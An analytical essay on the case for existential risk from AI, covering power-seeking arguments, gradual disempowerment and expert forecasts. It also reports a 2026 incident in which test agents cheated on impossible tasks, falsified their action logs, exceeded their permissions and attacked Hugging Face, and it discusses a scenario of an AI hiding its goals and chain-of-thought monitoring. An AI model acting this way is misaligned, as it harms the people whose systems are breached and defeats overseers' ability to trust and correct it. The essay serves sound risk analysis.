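Carlsmith's second premise is probably the least disputed. A system that can complete a whole project is worth more to a business than one that only answers questions, and many programmers already spend their days supervising AI agents. A company that sells safe tools instead will struggle to compete with one that sells agents, because the tools need constant human attention.

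AlgorithmWatch objects that stories about superintelligence treat technological progress as inevitable. It argues that they turn speculation about future AI into a fixed assumption in policy debates, although society could choose not to build such AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says superintelligence is inevitable. It has less force against Carlsmith, who gave a 48 per cent chance that at least one of his first two premises would fail. Society could also ban such AI even if there were strong incentives to build it.

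### How hard is alignment?

Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for good results, which can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward may not match what the developers want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal even if the reward is right. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Developers may miss a bad goal in a more complex system, because nobody fully understands how such systems work and the system might have reason to hide that goal.

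Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts all this but thinks it falls far short of what the argument needs. A system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but not worrying. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that the harm hardly matters by comparison. None of the known examples comes close to this degree of misalignment, and many involve very simple systems.

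Thorstad also argues that one part of the problem gets easier as systems improve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and so gave everyone tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, which was already far from the best language model available, it refused and explained that the aim was to reduce suffering. A system that understands ordinary moral language doesn't need a complete formula for human values to follow an instruction sensibly.

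This is a good answer to the old worry that a machine would follow instructions too literally, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own. A system could understand a moral rule without caring about it, as human fraudsters often do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, although a model of that generation could presumably have explained why this was wrong. Cappelen and colleagues also note that existing alignment techniques have an uninspiring record.

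Yudkowsky and Soares defend a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

- developers grow modern AI more than they design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, so they don't choose its goals directly;
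- the goals that result may be only loosely related to the training, much as evolution shaped people to eat energy-rich food and they invented sweeteners with no calories;
- very few of the goals a system might end up with are best achieved in a world that still contains healthy, free people;
- a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity;
- people couldn't learn from the failure, because they would be dead.

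The journalist Jesse Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who see advanced AI as an existential risk have long argued that a machine could kill us without malice, and that their usual example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

This claim isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, because it assumes that somebody has built superintelligence. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that nobody would be able to build even systems less capable than that by 2070. If his first two premises are true, his other figures imply a risk of about 10 per cent. That is still far from the book's claim, and the disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a system that had gone wrong.

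Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers no real evidence and that nobody can test its theory. They wrote for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The complaint is partly right. No safe experiment can show what a superintelligence would do, and the theory is compatible with an AI behaving well today. But researchers can test some of the steps, such as whether unintended goals become rarer or more common as training methods and models improve. The comparison with evolution is also much too loose to justify the book's certainty, because developers can inspect their models and tell them what they want, if imperfectly, and evolution had no equivalent of either.

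The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* also argues that much of the book makes sense only if AI will become conscious and so really want things. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a dispute about words, because the chess program Stockfish will beat you whether or not it "wants" to win. That is true, but Stockfish does nothing to stop people from closing it. The argument for existential risk depends on how widely a system pursues its goals and what it will do to protect them, and these are open questions even if consciousness is irrelevant.

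### Is useful power the same as pursued power?

The usual explanation for why an AI with an odd goal would try to gain power over people is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things help with almost any goal. Whether an AI is trying to cure cancer or make paperclips, it will do better with money and computers, and it won't do either if somebody shuts it down.

Pinker has long argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, he repeats this in his open letter. In an earlier exchange about AI scaling, he mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed the argument, because instrumental convergence doesn't require any such lust. An AI could seek power as a means to something else, just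 as a person buys petrol. Under the related orthogonality thesis, a system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't automatically bring kindness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post named after the book it discusses, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this thesis one of the crucial supports of the book's case.

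Thorstad makes an objection that the commenters' reply doesn't meet. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal realisation*: certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with existentially catastrophic results.

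Money would help most people get what they want, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Of those who would, hardly any want to rule the world. Each claim is therefore much stronger than the one before, and Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often support only the first.

He is right that the usefulness of power doesn't establish the last claim. But Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, which is weaker than a claim about a wide range of agents. If companies build 1,000 systems with independently acquired goals, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeking catastrophic power, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. This calculation exaggerates the danger if most systems descend from a few carefully tested models, or if the other 999 would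 help to stop the exception. Still, human history offers some support for the premise. Few people want to conquer the world, but several have tried, and they failed largely because they needed the cooperation of others and were no more capable than their enemies.

The power-seeking premise has a large effect on the overall risk estimate. If Thorstad's argument persuaded someone to lower the probability of power-seeking from 65 to 5 per cent, and they kept Carlsmith's other figures, their estimate of the overall risk would be about 0.4 per cent.

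### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. The most influential result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Power is the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from where it is:

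Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onward if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. E is the average over the rewards the states might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can do next, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

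Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, where it can stay in any state or move to another. The four possible destinations, including shutdown, have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but we don't know which has which. In 18 of the 24 possible assignments, the best destination is in the room, so a patient agent will avoid shutdown. In the other six, shutdown is best. On average, the best reward available in the room is 2.75, while the reward for shutdown is 1.5. Under the formula, these averages are also the power of being in the room and of being shut down.

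Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one state offers every option that another does, perhaps after relabelling some states, the first has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be better. Because shutdown usually leaves only one option, avoiding it is better under most shufflings. They also conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

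Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, but the argument depends on a claim about disempowering humanity. An agent that wanted to benefit people or save the whales would also keep its options open. Resistance to shutdown would make a system that already wanted to disempower people more dangerous, but it doesn't show that a system would want to. Second, the further step to gathering resources at others' expense is only a conjecture. Third, even an agent that likes to keep its options open might not like them enough to cause a catastrophe.

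His second objection is that if counting states were a good guide to behaviour, the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in 75 per cent of the possible arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most patient agents would go there voluntarily. Turner and colleagues could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are worth about the same. But then we could no longer predict the agent's choice from the number of states, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

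The third objection, and I think the most damaging one for the theorem as evidence about real systems, would be a claim about training.

Shuffling an agent's values shows how it would behave with different values, but gives little evidence of how likely it was to acquire them. A person who helps an old lady across the road would rob her if the values they place on helping and robbing were swapped, but upbringing and conscience make that swap very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of bad shufflings without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad argues that training could shape an AI's values much as upbringing shapes a person's.

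Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár try to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and find that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result depends on simplifying assumptions, including one about how training selects among those goals. If training reliably favours the goals that developers intended, the result no longer follows. The theorems therefore show that avoiding shutdown would be common among agents whose goals are effectively random, but they do not establish how random the goals of trained systems are.

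### From seeking power to taking it

A system that seeks power may not get much. Carlsmith gave only a 40 per cent chance that harmful power-seeking, if it happened, would grow until it disempowered all of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to rely on many ordinary protections, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system may access. They also doubt that anyone would give a system control of something important before it had proved reliable in less dangerous work.

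Defenders would have AI too. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* accepts that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but suggests that the same technology could quickly produce vaccines, perhaps even one against every such threat. This helps only if the defending systems are trustworthy and the defence arrives in time, and a vaccine takes longer to manufacture and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

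*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with others at the AI Futures Project, describes how protections might fail. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people hand over more and more to it. In 2030 it releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes this ending with incredulity and reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

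The ending shows why a record of good behaviour might not be enough. If a system knows that behaving badly now would reduce its power later, testing it in minor jobs may reveal very little. But the plot also requires the system to have a lasting goal, to hide that goal from everyone who studies it, and to face no other AI able or willing to expose it. Defenders of the scenario can reply that a superintelligence would manage all this, but then the result depends heavily on how large its lead in capability is, because a system only slightly better than its supervisors would find it much harder.

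The two letter-writers disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both regard AI as dangerous and want governments to regulate but not ban it. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and admits he underestimated both language models and the recklessness of the companies selling them. He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control.

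It is also unclear what would count as disempowerment. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks when a gain in power for AI systems would mean a loss of power for humanity. AI systems could gain power without humanity losing it. For example, if AI lets people cure diseases they couldn't cure before, both may be able to do more. People might also be disenfranchised, in Bales's terms, but remain rich, safe and able to live as they pleased. Thorstad reports that Bales argues many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

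### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens for long enough risks strikes, falling revenue or revolt.

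If AI does nearly all the work, that dependence weakens. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, much as some governments funded by oil have little need of their citizens' consent. AI systems might also produce most of the news and entertainment, and so shape what people think of these changes. These effects could reinforce each other. Companies that had grown rich through AI could use their money to win laws that let them replace more people.

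Each step of giving AI more responsibility might be sensible for whoever took it. A firm that kept human managers would lose business to firms that didn't, and a general who insisted on approving every decision might lose a war. The final outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. Some people in the industry take this possibility seriously. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

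An obvious objection is that people would still own the companies, vote in elections and have AI advisers that could warn them. Landowners and pensioners keep considerable influence today without working. If alignment succeeds, each person might have an AI representative far better at defending their interests than any lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that property and votes protect people only as far as institutions enforce them, and that those institutions would change. An AI adviser can also warn people that competition is making everyone worse off, yet be unable to stop it.

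The strength of this argument depends on whether people could still coordinate after noticing the problem. They have sometimes limited harmful competition, as with the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and a slow loss of influence gives them more time to act than a sudden takeover would. But a slow loss provides no clear moment at which everyone would agree to act, and it might become irreversible before it became unpopular, especially if AI systems already ran the police and the army.

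Gradual disempowerment could add to the risk Carlsmith calculates, because it does not depend on his premise about power-seeking and could happen even if alignment turned out to be easy. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic takeover is 5 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe through gradual disempowerment if no takeover happens is also 5 per cent. The combined risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9.8 per cent. The figure for gradual disempowerment is invented, and much less work has been done on estimating that risk than on estimating the risk of takeover.

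Carlsmith assigned his highest probability to his last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but this premise is a moral claim as well as a prediction. People who don't consider the absence of future lives a loss may reject it, and so may people who expect AI successors to be wiser than we are. If disempowerment had only a 50 per cent chance of being existentially catastrophic, his 2021 estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would fall from 5.1 to 2.7 per cent, while the chance of humanity losing power would remain 5.4 per cent.

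## What do experiments, incidents and forecasts show about the risk?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Carlsmith wrote his argument years before AI systems could do this, so the incident provides some evidence about his premises on alignment and power-seeking. It can't show directly how likely a permanent takeover is. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Researchers and forecasters can only estimate the chance that later systems will be, and their estimates differ enormously.

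### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. It had left out some of the protections in its public products to find out what the models could do.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents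 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks have no solution of the intended kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents looked for ways to cheat when they could have reported that their task was impossible and stopped.

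The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had inferred from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

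More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. One agent hesitated because it had no permission, then continued when another sent it "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

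Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records, all of which came from small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not a person.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters.

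The investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model, and they didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

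### Warning shot or contained failure?

One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The agents did several things that people worried about AI takeover had predicted. They gathered passwords and access that might be useful later, and carried on after recognising that they had no permission. Some ruined their own chances on the test to get information for the others. Together, the agents did things that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done.

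This is fairly good evidence that AI agents will sometimes pursue useful resources at other people's expense. It is much weaker evidence for what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit, because the agents were trying to pass a test. When some of them lost access to Hugging Face, they decided to wait until it came back.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, took a milder view. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and describes it as somewhat cautiously exploring what it could do. Fortune also suggested that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating. But the reports published in August show that many agents reasoned explicitly about how to cheat, which counts against this.

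OpenAI responded to the failure by quarantining the research model, pausing some of its training and strengthening its monitoring, but only after the agents had been active for well over a week. An agent with larger aims could have used that time to do lasting damage. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

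How much the incident should change someone's estimate that alignment is very hard depends on how much more likely the incident was if alignment is very hard than if it isn't. Suppose someone began with an estimate of 10 per cent. If they think the incident was twice as likely if alignment is very hard, their estimate should rise to about 18 per cent, and if they think it was four times as likely, to about 31 per cent. Someone who thinks any capable system would have cheated on an impossible test with its protections removed should hardly change their estimate.

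### OpenAI's tests after the incident

OpenAI then measured how often a model compromises computer systems while taking ExploitGym, with and without the standard ChatGPT set-up, which includes the instructions and software that surround the model in the public product. With this set-up, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold.

This is the best evidence that the July attack was a bounded failure, because it suggests that ordinary protections prevent most of the behaviour. But OpenAI's summary gives the ratio and not the rates, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. If 3 per cent of agents misbehaved without protections and 0.03 per cent did with them, a company running 50,000 agents would still have 15 that misbehaved, down from 1,500. In July, a request for help from one agent attracted more than 50 others within hours. With protections in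 place, other agents would presumably be less willing to join, so 15 scattered offenders might achieve very little, but the test covered single agents, so it doesn't show what a large group would do.

OpenAI also tested its monitoring systems on the records of the incident. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a separate AI system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but detecting an incident one has already studied is easier than detecting a new one. The method also works only while models write down what they are planning. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents showed great interest in altering the record of their actions but none in altering their written reasoning, though later models might be less open in theirs.

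The third finding comes from OpenAI's review of one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Agents had become more likely to probe systems they weren't meant to touch and to communicate without permission. Training, which Thorstad compares to upbringing, had then reinforced some of the probing. This result comes from one company's training, and OpenAI has since changed its methods, for example by rewarding agents that stop when a task turns out to be impossible. If those changes work, the same monitors should detect the behaviour less often.

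OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models are reaching a level of capability that "could allow for real loss of control". Its competitor Anthropic mentions existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Mint's *AI race*. A prospectus is weak evidence, because companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk. OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence, since admitting that its models are hard to control gives regulators a reason to delay its products. But the statement is about what the models are able to do, and is little evidence of how likely they are to do it.

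### What AI researchers expect

The largest regular survey on the subject comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 of them were eligible for the analysis.

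Respondents to the main question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

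The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 13.5 per cent. The median better shows what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean gives the expected value for someone who trusts all the researchers equally.

In the 2023 round, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI that surpasses humans were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

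The low response rate matters more than the size of the sample. Nobody knows what the 90 per cent who didn't answer would have said, but if their average had been 5 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be only about 6 per cent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in an earlier round and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues, and this may make the figures too low.

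Answers in other surveys depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to a similar question was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a survey for which University College London approached more than 4,000 AI researchers. The results suggested that they are not especially worried about extinction. This needn't contradict AI Impacts, because a person can put the risk at 5 per cent and still worry more about something else. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop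 the development of the most advanced systems.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their agreement with the human median adds almost no evidence about the risk, because language models learn from what people write, and people have written a great deal about the earlier surveys.

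Some alarming figures cover disasters far smaller than an existential catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts gave estimates over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Examples of a catastrophic outcome included more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion.

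The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the predictions of AI experts with those of experienced forecasters, runs a panel that answers questions about AI repeatedly over several years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower change than the heads of AI companies predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

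The panel's members also disagree with each other. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent, while another quarter put it at only 30 per cent. In spring 2026 the Institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. That would be far worse than a $100 billion loss, but the billions of survivors might still recover.

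### The statements of September 2026

Several researchers publicly estimated the risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times) reports the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (Smartmania) describes interviews with current and former staff of the leading AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares the conditions attached to some of the estimates.

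| Person | Estimated chance of human extinction from AI | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

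These estimates are answers to different questions. A 10 per cent risk within ten years is a stronger claim than a 10 per cent risk at any time. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54 per cent. Williams's figure also depends on what governments and companies do. If someone put the risk at 70 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one, and thought the two cases equally likely, their overall estimate would be 45 per cent.

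The table covers only extinction, but AI Impacts also asked about disempowerment. Someone who puts the combined chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent might expect people to survive in most of those cases, which matters a great deal for the value of the future. Other researchers warned of losing control without giving a number. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

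The people in the table aren't a fair sample of the profession. Palisade Research, which ran the interviews, found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Hinton was responding to a figure that Hubinger had just made famous, so their estimates aren't independent and shouldn't count as separate measurements. Estimates from people outside the table vary much more. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

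### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world slowly, argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits. But there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no accepted theory predicts what goals a future system will have. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which is hard to trust on a question so unlike any they have got right before.

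Many people who worry about AI accept much of this. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". An article in the newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable", but adds that dismissing the fears entirely would be unwise.

The surveys contain evidence that their forecasts are unreliable. In the latest AI Impacts round, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view and that their answers depend partly on the wording. If their estimates of when AI will surpass people are this unstable, their estimates of extinction risk probably aren't much more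 reliable.

Past predictions of doom that failed are a reasonable starting point for judging the risk from AI, but they are a biased sample, because any prediction of human extinction that people can look back on must have been wrong. Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times cite nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug to argue that people usually adapt and fix problems as they appear. However, Y2K caused no disaster partly because engineers took the warning seriously and spent years on repairs.

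Critics also ask why AI researchers should count as experts on extinction. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on its consequences while ignoring other critics. Knowing how to train a model doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting how governments and armies will respond to it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Big Technology argues that such warnings are bad marketing for the companies, since they invite regulation and delays, but notes that speaking out can help a person's career.

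In November 2026, WIRED asked a panel of experts about the dangers of AI. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that one of them, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, objected that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence, while concrete dangers such as the use of AI in nuclear operations need rigorous testing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Despite these differences, most of the panel agreed that protective measures aren't keeping up with the technology.

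The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a number. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were too small to be worth reducing. Forecasters can also earn some trust by answering questions that can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute checks its panel's predictions as the results come in, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does the same for a survey about that year. A bad record on next year's test scores would be a reason to ignore a forecaster, though a good record is only weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

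A rough estimate of the risk may also be enough to judge a policy. Forethought values removing a 0.1 percentage point chance of a disaster that kills all Americans at $1 trillion. At that rate, a policy that cuts the risk by one-hundredth of its level is worth $1 trillion if the risk is 10 per cent, and $10 billion if it is 0.1 per cent. If the policy costs $5 billion, it is worthwhile on either estimate. If it costs $2 trillion, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20 per cent. Hubinger and Irving might disagree about the policy at that price, and nothing observed so far could show which of them was right.

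## If AI escaped human control, how much value would be lost?

MacAskill points out that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AI systems that took over would probably build their own. Barnett (2024) argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that treating takeover as simply a kind of extinction confuses an empty universe with one where another form of life has replaced us. How much value a takeover would destroy therefore depends on what the AI systems are like and what they want. The long-run loss would be about as large as with the asteroid if they feel nothing and turn everything into paperclips, but it might be small if they have rich and happy lives, even if they killed everyone in taking over.

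### What it is worth to lower the risk

Let an average future under human control be worth 1, an empty universe 0, and a future under AI control w. If the chance of takeover is r, the expected value of the future is (1 − r) + rw. Lowering the chance by p moves that much probability from a future worth w to one worth 1, so the gain is

p(1 − w)

The table gives the gain from lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point.

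| w | Gain | Assumptions that lead to this value |
|---|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | The AI systems have no experiences that matter and create nothing else of value |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | They have good lives or partly human values, but achieve half as much as people would |
| 1 | 0 | Their welfare counts as much as ours, and they create as much of it as people would |
| −1 | 0.02 | Their future contains as much net suffering as ours would contain net happiness |

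The 1 stands for the value of the future people would probably create, not the best possible future. The less value one expects from human control, the higher w is, even if one's view of AI stays the same. For example, an AI-controlled future might achieve 4 per cent of the best possible value. In that case, w would be 0.05 if people would achieve 80 per cent, but 0.4 if they would achieve only 10 per cent.

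Nobody knows what w is, but the expected gain depends only on its average. Someone might think there is a 60 per cent chance that w is 0, a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.5, and a 5 per cent chance each that it is 1.5 or −1. The average of w is then 0.175, so lowering the risk by a percentage point is worth 0.00825.

### The case for almost nothing

Yudkowsky thinks w is very close to zero. He writes that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless an AI system inherits human values in detail. In his ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith examines the philosophy behind this view and its implications.

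Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome strange minds living good lives, even without human bodies. They call this attitude cosmopolitan. But they claim that an AI system wouldn't create such minds unless somebody had managed to make it care about them.

They also think value is fragile, meaning that losing one ingredient can ruin the rest. Beings who never got bored might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Others might spend their lives in simulations with no contact with reality, or build a busy civilisation of machines that feel nothing.

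Whether such futures are worthless depends on how the ingredients of value combine. Suppose a future's value depends on consciousness, variety and contact with reality, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI-controlled future scores 0 on variety and 1 on the other two. Its value is zero if we multiply the scores, but two-thirds of the maximum if we average them. Multiplying makes sense for consciousness, because on many views nothing is good or bad for a being that feels nothing. It is harder to defend for variety, since Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific ways of getting human values slightly wrong.

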